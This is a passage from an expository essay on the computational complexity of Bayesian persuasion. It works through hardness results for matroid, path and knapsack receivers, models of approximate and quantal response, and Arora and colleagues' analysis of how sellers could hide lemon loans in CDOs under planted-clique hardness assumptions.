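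Recommending a single option may no longer be the sender's best plan either. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) studies receivers who may take any nearly best option. It gives an example with only two options and three states in which every scheme that recommends a single option earns the sender at most half of the maximum.

### Easy for the receiver, hard for the sender

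Fujii and Sakaue prove that the sender's problem can be hard even when the receiver's is easy, so the difficulty of the receiver's problem does not fully explain the size of the sender's program.

Most of their cases are matroids, which are families of allowed sets with two properties. Any part of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, the receiver can always add some item from the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. When the items' values add up, the receiver always gets the best set by taking items from most to least valuable and skipping any that would make the set not allowed. A knapsack generally lacks the second property. In the A, B, C example, the shopper can afford A alone or B with C, but she can't afford to add B or C to A.

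| Allowed sets | Example | How the receiver finds the best one |
|---|---|---|
| At most k items (uniform matroid) | A portfolio of 10 stocks | Take the k most valuable |
| A limited number from each group (partition matroid) | A committee with one person per group | Take the best in each group |
| Links that form no loop (graphic matroid) | An electrical grid | Take links in order of value, skipping any that would close a loop |
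| Routes between two points (paths) | A taxi journey | Run a shortest-path algorithm |

Fujii and Sakaue prove that, for each of the three matroids, it is NP-hard to compute a scheme that earns the sender any constant fraction of his maximum, however small. For paths, where both sides want to minimize costs, it is NP-hard to compute a scheme that keeps the sender's cost within any constant multiple of his minimum. These results hold even when both sides' payoffs are sums over the items. The result for partition matroids holds even when every group has two members.

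The receiver can also check recommendations easily in the matroid cases, because the swap test is enough. A portfolio of 10 stocks out of 30 is the best one if none of the 20 stocks outside it is worth more than any of the 10 inside, which takes at most 200 comparisons to check. For each recommended portfolio, this replaces 30 million constraints with 200, but the sender still has 30 million portfolios he might recommend.

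The proof for portfolios shows that the sender's problem is hard because he has to find one belief that settles many comparisons in his favour, even though the receiver only has to sort her stocks by value. The proof turns a system of linear equations into a persuasion problem. Each equation becomes three stocks, worth 1, 1 + d and 1 − d to the receiver, where d measures how far her belief is from solving the equation. She can hold as many stocks as there are equations. If her belief solves an equation, its three stocks are worth the same. Otherwise, one of them is worth more than 1 and takes a place in her portfolio that a stock worth exactly 1 could have had. A sender who wants to sell the stocks that are always worth 1 therefore needs her to hold a belief that solves as many equations as possible. It is NP-hard even to distinguish systems in which nearly all the equations can hold together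 from systems in which hardly any can.

The partition result has a similar source. A receiver who picks one of two people for each of many committee seats behaves like a group of receivers who hear the same public message and each make a yes-or-no choice. Dughmi and Xu had already proved that a sender facing such a group can't efficiently guarantee any constant fraction of his maximum unless P = NP, even if he only wants to maximize the number of receivers who choose "yes".

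An earlier paper, *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2014), supports the same conclusion. It considers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a third party decides what the players learn. The players can compute their equilibrium strategies in polynomial time, yet choosing the best information to give them is hard. Dughmi concludes that the hardness of signalling is distinct from the hardness of finding an equilibrium.

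The sender's problem is also hard when the receiver faces a knapsack constraint. If every item costs 1 and the budget is k, the constraint is a uniform matroid, so the result for portfolios applies directly. With unequal costs, the receiver's own problem may be hard as well.

### When there are few states

The sender's problem is tractable for matroids if the number of states is fixed and the receiver's payoffs add up over items. Fujii and Sakaue's algorithm extends a method that Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, developed for public messages. The algorithm works because only a few sets can be best responses.

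Take the investor with 30 stocks and suppose there are two states. Her belief is then a single number, and the expected value of each stock is a straight line in that number. Two lines cross at most once, so there are at most 435 crossings. Her ranking of the stocks doesn't change between crossings, and neither does her best portfolio. At most 436 of the 30 million portfolios therefore matter. The sender finds them by running the greedy rule once in each interval, then solves a program with about 190,000 constraints instead of 900 trillion. (Fujii and Sakaue assume away certain exact ties, which can make exponentially many sets optimal at the same belief.)

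The number of regions grows quickly as states are added. With three states, the crossings become lines that divide a plane into at most 94,831 regions, and with four states the limit is about 13.7 million. In general, the limit grows as n²ᵈ, where n is the number of items and d is one less than the number of states. If each of the 30 stocks could independently be good or bad, there would be about a billion states, and the method would be useless.

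This approach also fails for paths because, even with two states, the number of routes that are shortest at some belief can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the network. Fujii and Sakaue conclude that paths need a different approach.

The method also works for a shopper who fills a knapsack greedily. The sender can list her possible rankings in the same way and run her greedy rule on each. When there are few states, he can plan efficiently against that rule, even though finding her best basket may be hard.

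### When the receiver's problem is hard too

Pricing theory shows how a hard problem for the follower makes the leader's problem harder. Grüne and colleagues proved that Stackelberg pricing is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, settling a question that earlier work on the knapsack pricing game had left open. To show that the leader can earn at least T, one must give a price list and a basket that brings in T at those prices, then check that no other feasible basket is better for the follower. A receiver needs this last check before she obeys a recommendation. If the follower's problem were easy, one could do the check by solving it, and the leader's question would belong to NP. When the follower's problem is NP-complete, the check adds a second layer of difficulty.

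Their hardness proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second. The leader's prices encode a setting of the first group. The follower can avoid paying for one valuable item only if she finds a setting of the second group that makes the formula false, so the leader earns the full amount only if no such setting exists. The result still holds if the leader can't set negative prices.

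Persuading an exact receiver raises a question of the same form: is there a scheme under which no recommended set has a better alternative? But the completeness proof, like the other pricing results, doesn't automatically apply to persuasion.

Evaluating a single option can also require a hard search. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) studies receivers who care about something other than expected value, such as the average of an option's worst outcomes. Merging two messages that recommend the same option can then make the receiver reject it, because the merger changes which outcomes count as the worst. Chen solves this by writing each option's value as the maximum of several linear functions of the receiver's belief and including the applicable function in each recommendation. If all the functions are listed in the input, the sender can compute his best scheme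 in polynomial time.

The problem becomes NP-hard when a compact rule describes the lines instead. In Chen's proof, the state is one of n equally likely points in a network. The safe option is always worth 1. The sender wants the receiver to take the other option, which lets her bet on any group of K points that are all directly linked to one another (a clique). The receiver wins 1 if the state is in her group. If the network has no such group, this option is worth nothing.

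If there is a clique of size K, the sender can recommend the ticket exactly when the state is in it. The receiver then knows that she can win, so the ticket is worth 1, the same as the safe option. The sender therefore sells it with probability K/n. If there is no such clique, he never sells it. Deciding whether he can reach K/n therefore means deciding whether the clique exists, which is NP-hard. Checking every group for a clique of 10 in a network of 100 points could take up to about 17 trillion checks.

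Without a message, the receiver would also have to solve the clique problem to value the ticket, since it is worth either K/n or nothing. But she can choose well without valuing it, because it can't be worth more than the safe option. After the sender's message, she knows which 10 points remain possible and can check the 45 links between them. The sender faces most of the difficulty in this example too.

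### Agreeing in advance to follow all the advice

So far the receiver has judged each recommendation after hearing it. Fujii and Sakaue also consider a weaker test, CCE-persuasiveness, named after the coarse correlated equilibrium in game theory. The receiver decides only once, before any message, whether to follow all the sender's advice or ignore it all. In their example, an investor can buy an investment trust or build her own portfolio. If she buys the trust, its manager chooses stocks according to a policy that she knows in advance.

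Let C be the expected value of her best choice without any information. The constraints on pairs of sets then give way to a single one:

Σ μ(θ) φ(S | θ) r(S, θ) ≥ C, summed over all states and sets.

Xu uses the same test for recommendation software, which a user either adopts or abandons as a whole.

Every scheme that passes the original test also passes this one, and some schemes pass only this one, so the sender does at least as well. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gives an example with a company that wants to keep a rival out of its market. The market is easy to enter with probability 0.3 and hard otherwise. The rival can enter, stay out or propose a partnership, which costs nothing in a hard market. If the rival decides after hearing the advice, the best scheme earns the company 0.55. If the rival commits to following the advice before hearing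 it, the company earns 0.7 by recommending "stay out" in every hard market and half of the easy ones. A rival free to reconsider would reject that advice, so the weaker test is suitable only when a contract or a reputation holds the receiver to her promise.

Having only one constraint also makes the sender's problem much easier. He can give the receiver's payoff a single weight y and, in each state, recommend the set with the highest s + y × r. He adjusts y until her average payoff comes down to C, mixing between tied sets if necessary. If both payoffs add up over items, so does s + y × r, and the greedy rule or a shortest-path algorithm finds the best set. Fujii and Sakaue prove that he can get as close as he likes to his maximum in polynomial time for matroids, and they extend the approach to paths. If his payoff has diminishing returns, he can still guarantee himself about 63% of the maximum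 for matroids. For a knapsack constraint, each step requires solving another knapsack problem.

Even with commitment, the problem can be hard to compute. Celli and colleagues study several receivers who act in sequence and affect one another's payoffs. They find a polynomial-time method for two receivers but prove that the problem is NP-hard for three or more.

The receiver needs to know what following the advice is worth. If payoffs add up over items, this depends only on how often each item appears in the recommended baskets in each state, so the sender might publish those frequencies instead of the full scheme. The receiver would then have to trust that some mixture of affordable baskets produces them. *The Complexity of Recognizing Facets for the Knapsack Polytope* (2022) proves that deciding whether such a mixture exists is NP-complete. In the proof, every item appears half the time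 and the budget is half the items' total cost. The average basket therefore costs the whole budget, and since no basket can cost more, every basket in the mixture must cost exactly that much. This is possible only if the items split into two groups of equal cost, and deciding whether they do is a known NP-complete problem.

### If she underestimates C

She also has to know C, which is NP-hard to compute for a knapsack. If she underestimates C, she will agree to schemes that leave her worse off than her best uninformed choice, though by no more than the size of her error.

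In the A, B, C example, C is 100, the value of B and C together. When the sender recommends A, the receiver loses 20 if A is worth 80 and 60 if it is worth 40. He therefore starts with the good state, where each sale lowers her payoff less. Recommending A every time it is good sells it with probability 0.3 and lowers her average payoff by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to 94. If she thinks that C is only 70, he can lower her payoff by another 24. Each sale in the bad state lowers it by 60, so he can sell A with an extra probability of 24/60 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7.

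| Her estimate of C | Chance that she buys A | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 94 | 0.3 | 94 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 70 |
| 52 | 1 | 52 |

The sender gains most from the first errors in the receiver's estimate. If her estimate is 6% too low, he can sell A 30% of the time, but selling it another 30% of the time lowers her payoff by a further 18. A method that guarantees only half the best value might give her an estimate as low as 50, and he would then sell A every time. A method that gets within 1% gives her an estimate of at least 99, so he sells A at most 5% of the time. She needs to run this method only once, before any message arrives, whereas checking recommendations means solving a new problem after each one.

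How much the sender has harmed the receiver depends on what she would have done without him. A shopper who takes the most valuable item first would have bought A anyway and got 52, so a scheme worth 52 leaves her no worse off. If she correctly estimates what her own method achieves, agreeing to the scheme can't leave her worse off than using that method without information. A greedy shopper would get 100 on her own, so she would turn down the scheme that reduced her average to 76 when she responded to each message separately. She is at risk if she underestimates how well she would do alone, and a sender who can influence that estimate has a reason to lower it.

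## How much approximate choice changes what the sender can gain

Many shortcuts do much better than the greedy rule does in the A, B, C example. If a receiver always chooses an option nearly as good as the best one, the sender may have little to gain from her errors. Theorists have proved this for some choices, but the proofs rely on conditions that baskets and portfolios rarely meet.

### A limit on the effect of small errors

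Chen and Lin study a receiver who, after every message, takes an approximate best response (one within γ of the best) with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the time she may take any action. The sender's payoff ranges from 0 to 1. They ask how much he can get if her errors help him as much as possible, and how much he can guarantee himself if they hurt him as much as possible.

They make two assumptions about the receiver's payoffs. In every state, one option is strictly better than all the others, and Δ is the smallest lead that the best option has over the runner-up in any state. Every option is also the best one in at least one state. If μ_min is the prior probability of the least likely state, both amounts differ from the sender's optimum in the standard model by at most

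γ/(μ_min·Δ) + δ,

provided that the first term is below 1.

The judge deciding between conviction and acquittal meets both assumptions, with μ_min = 0.3 and Δ = 1. If her verdicts are always within 0.03 of the best, the limit is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, so the prosecutor's conviction rate must lie between 50% and 70%. The true range is narrower. The judge may convict once her belief in guilt reaches 0.485, and she must convict above 0.515. The prosecutor can therefore get 0.3/0.485, or about 62%, if she convicts whenever she may, and about 58% if she convicts only when she must.

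The proof mixes honest advice into the sender's scheme. The sender starts with the recommendations that are best for him in the standard model, but with a small probability α he instead recommends the option that is best for the receiver in the actual state. Every option is best in some state, so the sender honestly recommends it with probability at least α·μ_min. In those cases it beats every alternative by at least Δ, which raises its average lead over each alternative by at least α·μ_min·Δ. Once α is slightly above γ/(μ_min·Δ), the lead exceeds γ, and the recommended option is the only one the receiver might take. The new scheme differs from the old one with probability α, so the sender loses at most α.

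In the courtroom, an α of 0.1 means the prosecutor reports honestly a tenth of the time. The prosecutor then sends the message "guilty" for 57 defendants in 100 instead of 60, and it raises the judge's belief to 0.526 instead of 0.5. Conviction now beats acquittal by 0.053, which is more than the judge's error.

The same device gives a bound on what the sender can gain from errors in his favour. Take any scheme and replace each message with the name of the option the receiver chooses after hearing it. She loses at most γ by obeying. Mixing in honest recommendations with α = γ/(μ_min·Δ) makes up for that loss, so an exact receiver would also obey the new scheme, and the sender can't get more from it than the standard optimum. Mixing lowers his payoff by at most α, so the original scheme gives him at most α more than that optimum.

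### Why the limit fails for baskets and portfolios

If every option is best in some state, there are at least as many states as options. With n options, the least likely state then has probability at most 1/n, so the limit is at least nγ/Δ. An investor who picks 10 stocks out of 30 has 30,045,015 options, so the limit is useless unless γ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of Δ. Even if the best portfolio always beat the runner-up by $1,000, the limit would be useful only if she chose to within about 1/300 of a cent. The limit is this weak because the honest recommendations are spread over 30 million portfolios, so each is too rare to outweigh even a tiny error.

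The first assumption is also a problem. Suppose each stock is either good or bad, and all good stocks are worth the same. If 12 are good, every portfolio of 10 good stocks ties for best.

The A, B, C example violates the second assumption because A is never the best choice. Greedy choice raises the sender's sales from zero to 60%. To see how this depends on the size of the error, suppose instead that the shopper buys A whenever its expected value is within γ of the 100 she could get from B and C. She then buys A only if she thinks it is the good version with probability at least (60 − γ)/40.

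| Error γ | Belief needed | Most often the sender can sell A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Impossible | Never |
| 20 | 1 | 30% |
| 30 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 48 or more | 0.3 or less | Always |

The theorem doesn't apply to a shopper who always gets within 1% of the best value. She is still safe here, but only because the good version of A is worth 20 less than the best basket. If that version were worth 99.5 instead of 80, an error of 0.5 would be enough to raise the sender's sales from zero to 30%. A method that guarantees only half the best value allows an error of 50, so that guarantee alone would not keep her safe.

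Options that are never strictly best can also hurt the sender. In an example from Chen and Lin with two equally likely states, the first option is worth nothing to the receiver in either state. The second is worth 1 in state two and nothing in state one. The sender earns 1 only if the receiver takes the first option in state one. If he reveals the state and she breaks ties in his favour, he earns ½ on average. If she breaks ties against him, she always takes the second option, which is optimal for her in both states, and he earns nothing.

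### A weaker condition

The same two researchers later relaxed their assumptions. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, require only that no option be weakly dominated, meaning that no other option or random mixture of options is at least as good at every belief. Each option then has some belief at which it beats all the others by at least a fixed amount G. For a sender whose payoff runs from 0 to 1, the effect of errors is at most

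2(1 + 2/μ_min)γ/G,

as long as γ is below G·μ_min/2. This limit covers a single choice, or repeated choices under a fixed scheme; a sender who keeps changing his scheme can sometimes do much better against a receiver who is still learning.

There no longer have to be as many states as options, which matters for some portfolios. Suppose exactly one of the 30 stocks will pay off, each is equally likely to be the one, and the investor wants to maximize her chance of holding it. The earlier theorem doesn't apply to her because there are only 30 states, far fewer than the number of possible 10-stock portfolios. But every portfolio is the best one at some belief. If she thinks the winner is equally likely to be any of a portfolio's 10 stocks, that portfolio is certain to contain it, and every other portfolio has at most a 90% chance. So G is 0.1, μ_min is 1/30, and the limit is 1,220γ. If her choice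 never lowers her chance of winning by more than 0.01 percentage points, the sender's payoff can change by at most about 0.12.

The weaker condition still fails for most combinatorial choices. With four states, at most 13.7 million of the investor's 30 million portfolios can be best at some belief, so more than half are weakly dominated. In a knapsack problem, adding a useful item to a basket with room for it produces a basket that dominates the original. Deleting the dominated options before applying the theorem would work only if the receiver never took them, but the greedy shopper takes A, which B and C together dominate.

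### A sender who plans for the worst

A cautious sender might assume that the receiver will choose whichever near-best option is worst for the sender. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* studies how such a sender should design his messages. The paper's three-state example shows why recommending a single action can greatly lower his payoff.

In that example, the receiver has two options, 0 and 1. States 0 and 1 each have a probability of, say, 49%, and a third state has a probability of 2%. The sender and receiver each get 1 if her option matches the state. In the third state, both get 0 whatever she chooses. The receiver may take any option whose value is less than 1 below that of the best, a very generous margin.

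If the sender uses three messages to reveal the state exactly, the wrong option in states 0 and 1 is worth 1 less than the right one, so she has to choose correctly and he earns 0.98. If he can only recommend option 0 or option 1, at least one recommendation must cover more than one state. The better option is then worth less than 1, so even a worthless option is within her margin. For example, if he recommends option 0 in both state 0 and the third state, she may respond with option 1, and he gets nothing from that message. He earns at most 0.49 however he uses the two recommendations. Even though the two sides want the same thing, he needs a third message to tell her when her choice doesn't matter.

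The standard merging argument fails here because merging two messages can bring new options within the receiver's margin. It still works if the two messages have the same best option and the same set of near-best options. With n options, there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to choose a best option and a set that includes it, so the sender never needs more messages than that. This limit is 4 for two options, 5,120 for ten, and a number with about nine million digits for the investor's 30 million portfolios.

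The paper gives efficient methods for problems with few options or few states. When there are few states, only some of these sets can occur, and the sender can find them by adding or removing one option at a time. But "efficient" means only that the running time is polynomial in the number of options, n. With two states, the method allows for up to 2n² beliefs at which a set could change, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for the 30 million portfolios.

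Finding the cautious sender's exact best scheme is NP-hard in general, even with a full list of the options, which would make the standard linear program easy to solve. The proof starts with the problem of deciding whether, in a list of n whole numbers that sum to zero, exactly half of the numbers also sum to zero. Each number becomes an equally likely state. One group of options hurts the sender if any state becomes too likely after a message, and another hurts him if any state that remains possible is too unlikely. To avoid both, each message must leave exactly half of the states possible, with equal probabilities. Two further options hurt him unless the numbers for those states sum to zero. He can therefore earn ½ only if exactly half of the numbers in the list sum to zero.

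The sender can get within any chosen ε of his best payoff in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. This result is mainly of theoretical interest because, with ten states, ten options and ε = 0.1, the proven limit on the number of messages has more than 3,700 digits, while the exact method needs at most 5,120 messages.

### Errors that are small only on average

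A receiver may choose well most of the time and occasionally make a large mistake. Lin and Chen consider one whose choices fall short of the best by at most γ on average across all messages. They prove that this can cost the sender an amount proportional to the square root of γ, which for a small γ is much larger than γ itself. Their example has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem. If the judge's average shortfall is 0.03, it shows that he can't be sure of convicting more than about

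0.6 − 2√(2 × 0.3 × 0.03) + 0.03 = 0.36

of defendants. To secure that much, he has to make his "guilty" message more reliable, so that her belief after hearing it is about 0.645. Acquittal is then worth 0.29 less to her than conviction, but she can still acquit 22% of the defendants he reports as guilty without exceeding her average.

| Judge's error | Conviction rate, errors against the prosecutor | Conviction rate, errors in his favour |
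|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| At most 0.03 on every verdict | 58% | 62% |
| 0.03 on average | 36% | 63% |

Occasional large errors by the judge can lower the prosecutor's conviction rate by 24 percentage points but raise it by only 3. Each error changes his total by one conviction, but the judge loses a full point when she convicts an innocent defendant, and when she wrongly acquits she loses only the small amount by which convicting was better.

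Quantal response is a more specific model of random error, in which the receiver is less likely to make a mistake the more it would hurt her. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply it to a receiver with two options, "yes" and "no". She says yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where d is how much more "no" is worth to her than "yes". At β = 0 she chooses each option with probability 1/2 whatever she believes, and as β grows, the probability that she chooses the better option approaches 1.

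Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, work through the prosecutor's problem with this kind of error, in a version that corresponds to β = 10. The usual 3/7 scheme leaves the judge indifferent, so she convicts only half of the defendants reported as guilty, or 30% of all defendants. Full honesty also leads her to convict about 30% of all defendants. By their formula, the prosecutor does best when a guilty report raises her belief in guilt to about 0.62. He then reports 48% of defendants as guilty, and she convicts 92% of those, or 44% of all defendants.

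The judge may also lean towards one verdict. The prosecutor's best conviction rate rises to about 49% if her default is to convict three times out of four, and falls to about 41% if her default is to acquit three times out of four. All of these rates are below the 60% he would get from an exact judge, although a judge who leaned strongly enough towards conviction would convict almost everybody.

Feng and colleagues prove that a sender who cares only about getting a "yes" should reveal more to a less rational receiver. His best scheme pools the states most favourable to a "yes" into one message and reveals every other state. The more random her choices are, the fewer states he should pool, because he needs a clearer case to get a reliable "yes".

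The pooling scheme designed for an exact receiver always gets the sender at least half of what he could get if he knew β. At worst, the pooled message leaves the receiver indifferent and she says yes half the time, and the most any scheme can achieve is a yes every time. For the judge with β = 10, he gets 30% instead of 44%. The guarantee requires him to reveal the states he doesn't pool. If he combines them into a single discouraging message, a mildly bad state that might have gotten an occasional "yes" is mixed with terrible ones, and his loss relative to the best scheme has no limit.

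If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no single scheme guarantees him a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff for every β. In the example that proves this, the receiver prefers "no" by 1 in one state and by 2 in the other, and the sender profits only from a "yes" in the second. He should hide roughly 1/β of the second-state cases among cases of the first. If β is 100, a sender who hides a tenth earns about 0.3% of what he would get by hiding a hundredth. This matters little in practice, since at β = 100 the receiver says yes less than once in 10⁴³ times.

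Feng and colleagues' results cover only two options. Chen and Lin show that quantal response with n options also fits their framework, with γ = log(nβ)/β and δ = 1/β when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At β = 100, going from two options to 30 million raises γ only from about 0.05 to 0.22, so by this measure the receiver's choices get only moderately worse. But with 30 million options, Chen and Lin's limit multiplies γ by at least 30 million.

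### Errors a sender can use

Random error hurts the prosecutor because an exact judge would have given him a 60% conviction rate. The seller of item A would sell nothing to an exact shopper, so error can only help him, but it helps very little. Suppose the shopper chooses between A and the basket of B and C by quantal response with β = 0.1. Even when she knows that A is worth 80, she buys it only 12% of the time. The seller does best to be completely honest, because each extra point of A's expected value adds more to his sales than the last.

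| Shopper | Sender's best scheme | Chance that she buys A | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | 0% | 100 |
| Quantal response, β = 0.1 | Full honesty | 4% | 99.2 |
| Greedy | 3/7 scheme | 60% | 76 |

The greedy shopper gives up 40 every time she hears a "good" report, while the random one usually gives up less. The sender can also plan around the greedy rule because he knows which basket she will take. If he knew only that her choice would be within 40 of the best, he couldn't be sure of any sale, since B and C would always be among the baskets she might take.

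A predictable error helps the prosecutor only if it makes the judge more willing to convict. If he knows that she convicts when her belief in guilt reaches 0.45, he can get 67% of defendants convicted. If he knows that she requires 0.55, he can get only 55% convicted, which is still much better than the 36% he can secure when he knows only that her errors average 0.03.

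## Options whose value the receiver cannot compute

The greedy shopper can value any basket by adding up its items, but she goes wrong because there are too many baskets to compare. Other receivers have only two options, to buy or not to buy, and can't work out what buying is worth. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a contrived example. A contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's prime factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two large primes, so he knows that the contract pays at, say, 3% or 9%. The buyer can read the whole contract but has no feasible way to find the factors.

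Their main result concerns a much more ordinary product, the bundles of loans that banks sold in large numbers before the 2008 financial crisis.

### How pooling protects a buyer

A lemon is a bad asset that the seller can recognize but the buyer can't. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that lemons can stop trade altogether. If a working used car is worth $1,000 to buyers and one car in five is worthless, buyers will pay at most $800 for a car picked at random. Owners of working cars will sell at that price only if they value them at least $200 less than buyers do. Arora and colleagues call this minimum gap the lemon cost.

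Pooling loans can make a seller's private knowledge matter less to buyers. A shorter version of the paper, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describes a bank with 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing. The bank knows the default rate, while buyers know only that it lies between 10% and 15%, so the pool is worth between $85 million and $90 million. The bank sells the senior tranche, a claim on the first $80 million that comes in, and keeps the rest. Buyers of this tranche lose money only if more than 20 mortgages default. If defaults are independent, a rate of 15% instead of 10% lowers the tranche's average payout by only about $150,000, so the bank's private knowledge hardly matters to buyers. Such a product is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

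The economist Peter DeMarzo proved a general version of this result for a seller who puts all the loans into a single CDO. Arora and colleagues consider a seller who sells thousands of CDOs and decides which loans go into each.

### Planting the lemons

In their model, loans come in N classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in good classes repay with probability ½, independently of one another, and loans in lemon classes always default. The seller knows which classes are lemons. Buyers know only that there are between 0 and 2n lemon classes, with every number equally likely. The seller offers M products, each containing D loans from D different classes, and everybody can see which loans each product contains. A product pays nothing if more than (D + b)/2 of its loans default, and a fixed amount otherwise. The margin b/2 is a few standard deviations.

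Suppose the seller has 10,000 classes of 40 loans and packs the loans into 1,000 products of 400. Each loan pays $1,000 or nothing. If all the classes are good, a product has 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The product fails if more than 230 loans default, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it pays $170,000.

Now suppose 200 of the classes are lemons. If buyers held the loans directly, the lemons would cost them $4 million, because each of the 8,000 lemon loans would otherwise have paid $500 on average. If the seller packs the loans at random, each product gets about 8 lemon loans, which raises its expected defaults from 200 to 204 and its chance of failure to 0.4%. About three more products fail, which costs buyers $0.5 million.

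But the seller can put 120 lemons into each of 66 products instead. Each product then has 260 expected defaults (the 120 lemons and half of the other 280 loans) and almost certainly fails. Buyers lose 66 × $170,000, or about $11 million, nearly three times what the lemons would have cost them without pooling. They lose so much because, when a product fails, the seller also keeps the repayments on its good loans, about $140,000 per product. Arora and colleagues call such a cluster a booby trap.

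The seller can ruin a large product by making a small share of its loans lemons. The number of defaults among D loans has a standard deviation of about √D/2, so a small multiple of √D lemons is enough. The example uses 6√D, which is 30% of a product with 400 loans but only 6% of one with 10,000.

An ordinary senior tranche limits buyers' losses because it pays out all the money that comes in, up to $170,000, so even a rigged one pays about $140,000. The table shows what the 200 lemon classes cost buyers in each case.

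| What buyers hold | Lemons packed at random | Lemons planted |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $4 million | $4 million |
| All-or-nothing products | $0.5 million | $11 million |
| Senior tranches | $0.01 million | $2 million |

### Looking for the trap

A buyer with unlimited computing power can protect herself without knowing which classes are lemons. She checks every set of 200 classes, about 10⁴²⁴ sets in all, for a group of products that each contain far too many classes from that set. A random packing would practically never put 120 of the same 200 classes into each of 66 products, so such a cluster is proof of tampering. If she finds none, the portfolio is safe whichever classes are the lemons.

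In this small market, she has a quicker test, which is to compare all 499,500 pairs of products. This would reveal the rigging almost immediately, because two honest products have about 16 classes in common, while two rigged ones have about 80, since both draw on the same 200 lemon classes. To hide the rigging, the seller needs more lemon classes, so that his rigged products overlap less, and a market large enough for the remaining overlap to look like chance. Arora and colleagues consider the fast tests they know of, which count overlaps and short cycles or use convex optimization, and choose sizes at which all of them should fail.

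The buyer then faces the hidden dense subgraph problem. A diagram of the products has a dot for each class and each product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. An honest seller gives each product D random lines. A dishonest seller picks m products and sends d of each one's lines to the 2n lemon classes. The problem is to tell which procedure produced a given diagram. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so if md²/n is much smaller than D√(M/N), d is around √D, and n and m are large enough.

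Under this assumption, the seller can hide a trap of about n√(M/N) products. If the lemons would cost n without pooling, then all-or-nothing products cost an unlimited buyer about n·N/(M√D) and a bounded buyer about n√(N/M), leaving out constants and logarithms. When the number of classes N is much larger than the number of products M but much smaller than M√D, pooling lowers the unlimited buyer's cost below n and raises the bounded buyer's above it. For senior tranches, the two costs are about n·N/(MD) and n√(N/(MD)), so even the bounded buyer does better than without pooling. The gap is widest when the seller builds an all-or-nothing CDO out of other all-or-nothing CDOs. The unlimited buyer's cost is then close to zero, while the bounded buyer loses nearly all of the N/4 that the product promises.

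Arora and colleagues write that most of these effects are significant when the quantities are in the thousands, but one of their examples needs a far larger market. For the CDO built from CDOs, they suggest N^0.8 products of N^0.3 loans each, up to 2N^0.8 lemon classes, and N^0.7 rigged products with 6√D lemons each. The seller has enough lemons for the rigged products only if N is at least 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion classes. Other sizes may need fewer classes, but the theorem doesn't establish that a real bank could have hidden a trap this way.

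### Why NP-hardness is not enough

This seller must be able to produce hard diagrams himself, knowing where the trap is, and they must look like those that honest sellers produce by chance. NP-hardness would be little use to him, because it concerns only the worst cases. Asking how hard one particular portfolio is to value also makes no sense, since a buyer's program might have the right answer written into it.

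Arora and colleagues must therefore assume average-case hardness, meaning that fast algorithms fail on typical diagrams from the two procedures. This doesn't follow from P ≠ NP. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the shorter version, calls the assumption plausible but warns that it could be false.

The hardness assumption was still unproved in late 2026. The best evidence for it comes from a related problem, planted clique. Somebody links each pair of n points with probability ½, then picks k points and links all of them to one another. The task is to find those k points, the clique. Exhaustive search can do this once k is slightly above 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million points. But Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that no known polynomial-time algorithm works when k is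 far below √n, which is 1,000 for a million points. Their own faster methods apply to cliques whose size is a fixed fraction of √n.

The implications for loan portfolios are less clear. Finding a planted dense cluster is at least as hard as planted clique for some sizes, according to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), but Arora and colleagues need a version with two kinds of dots. They cite an encryption scheme by Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson that relies on a similar assumption, though with smaller clusters. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues write in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) that nobody knows how to derive that scheme's assumption from planted clique. They also report a proof that the assumption withstands low-degree algorithms, which look for statistical traces of a cluster in small patterns of lines.

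Such proofs don't rule out other algorithms. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a paper from the same year titled "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false". *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) argues from low-degree evidence that finding a large planted cluster takes a long time, but in a setting where researchers expect noticing that one exists to be easier, and a buyer only needs to notice that. Long-standing hardness assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and independent researchers were examining the result, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

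### Is the mistake one of belief or of choice?

The buyer knows how likely each kind of loan is to default, how many lemon classes there might be, and which loans are in each product. If she still overpays for a rigged portfolio, there are two ways to describe her mistake.

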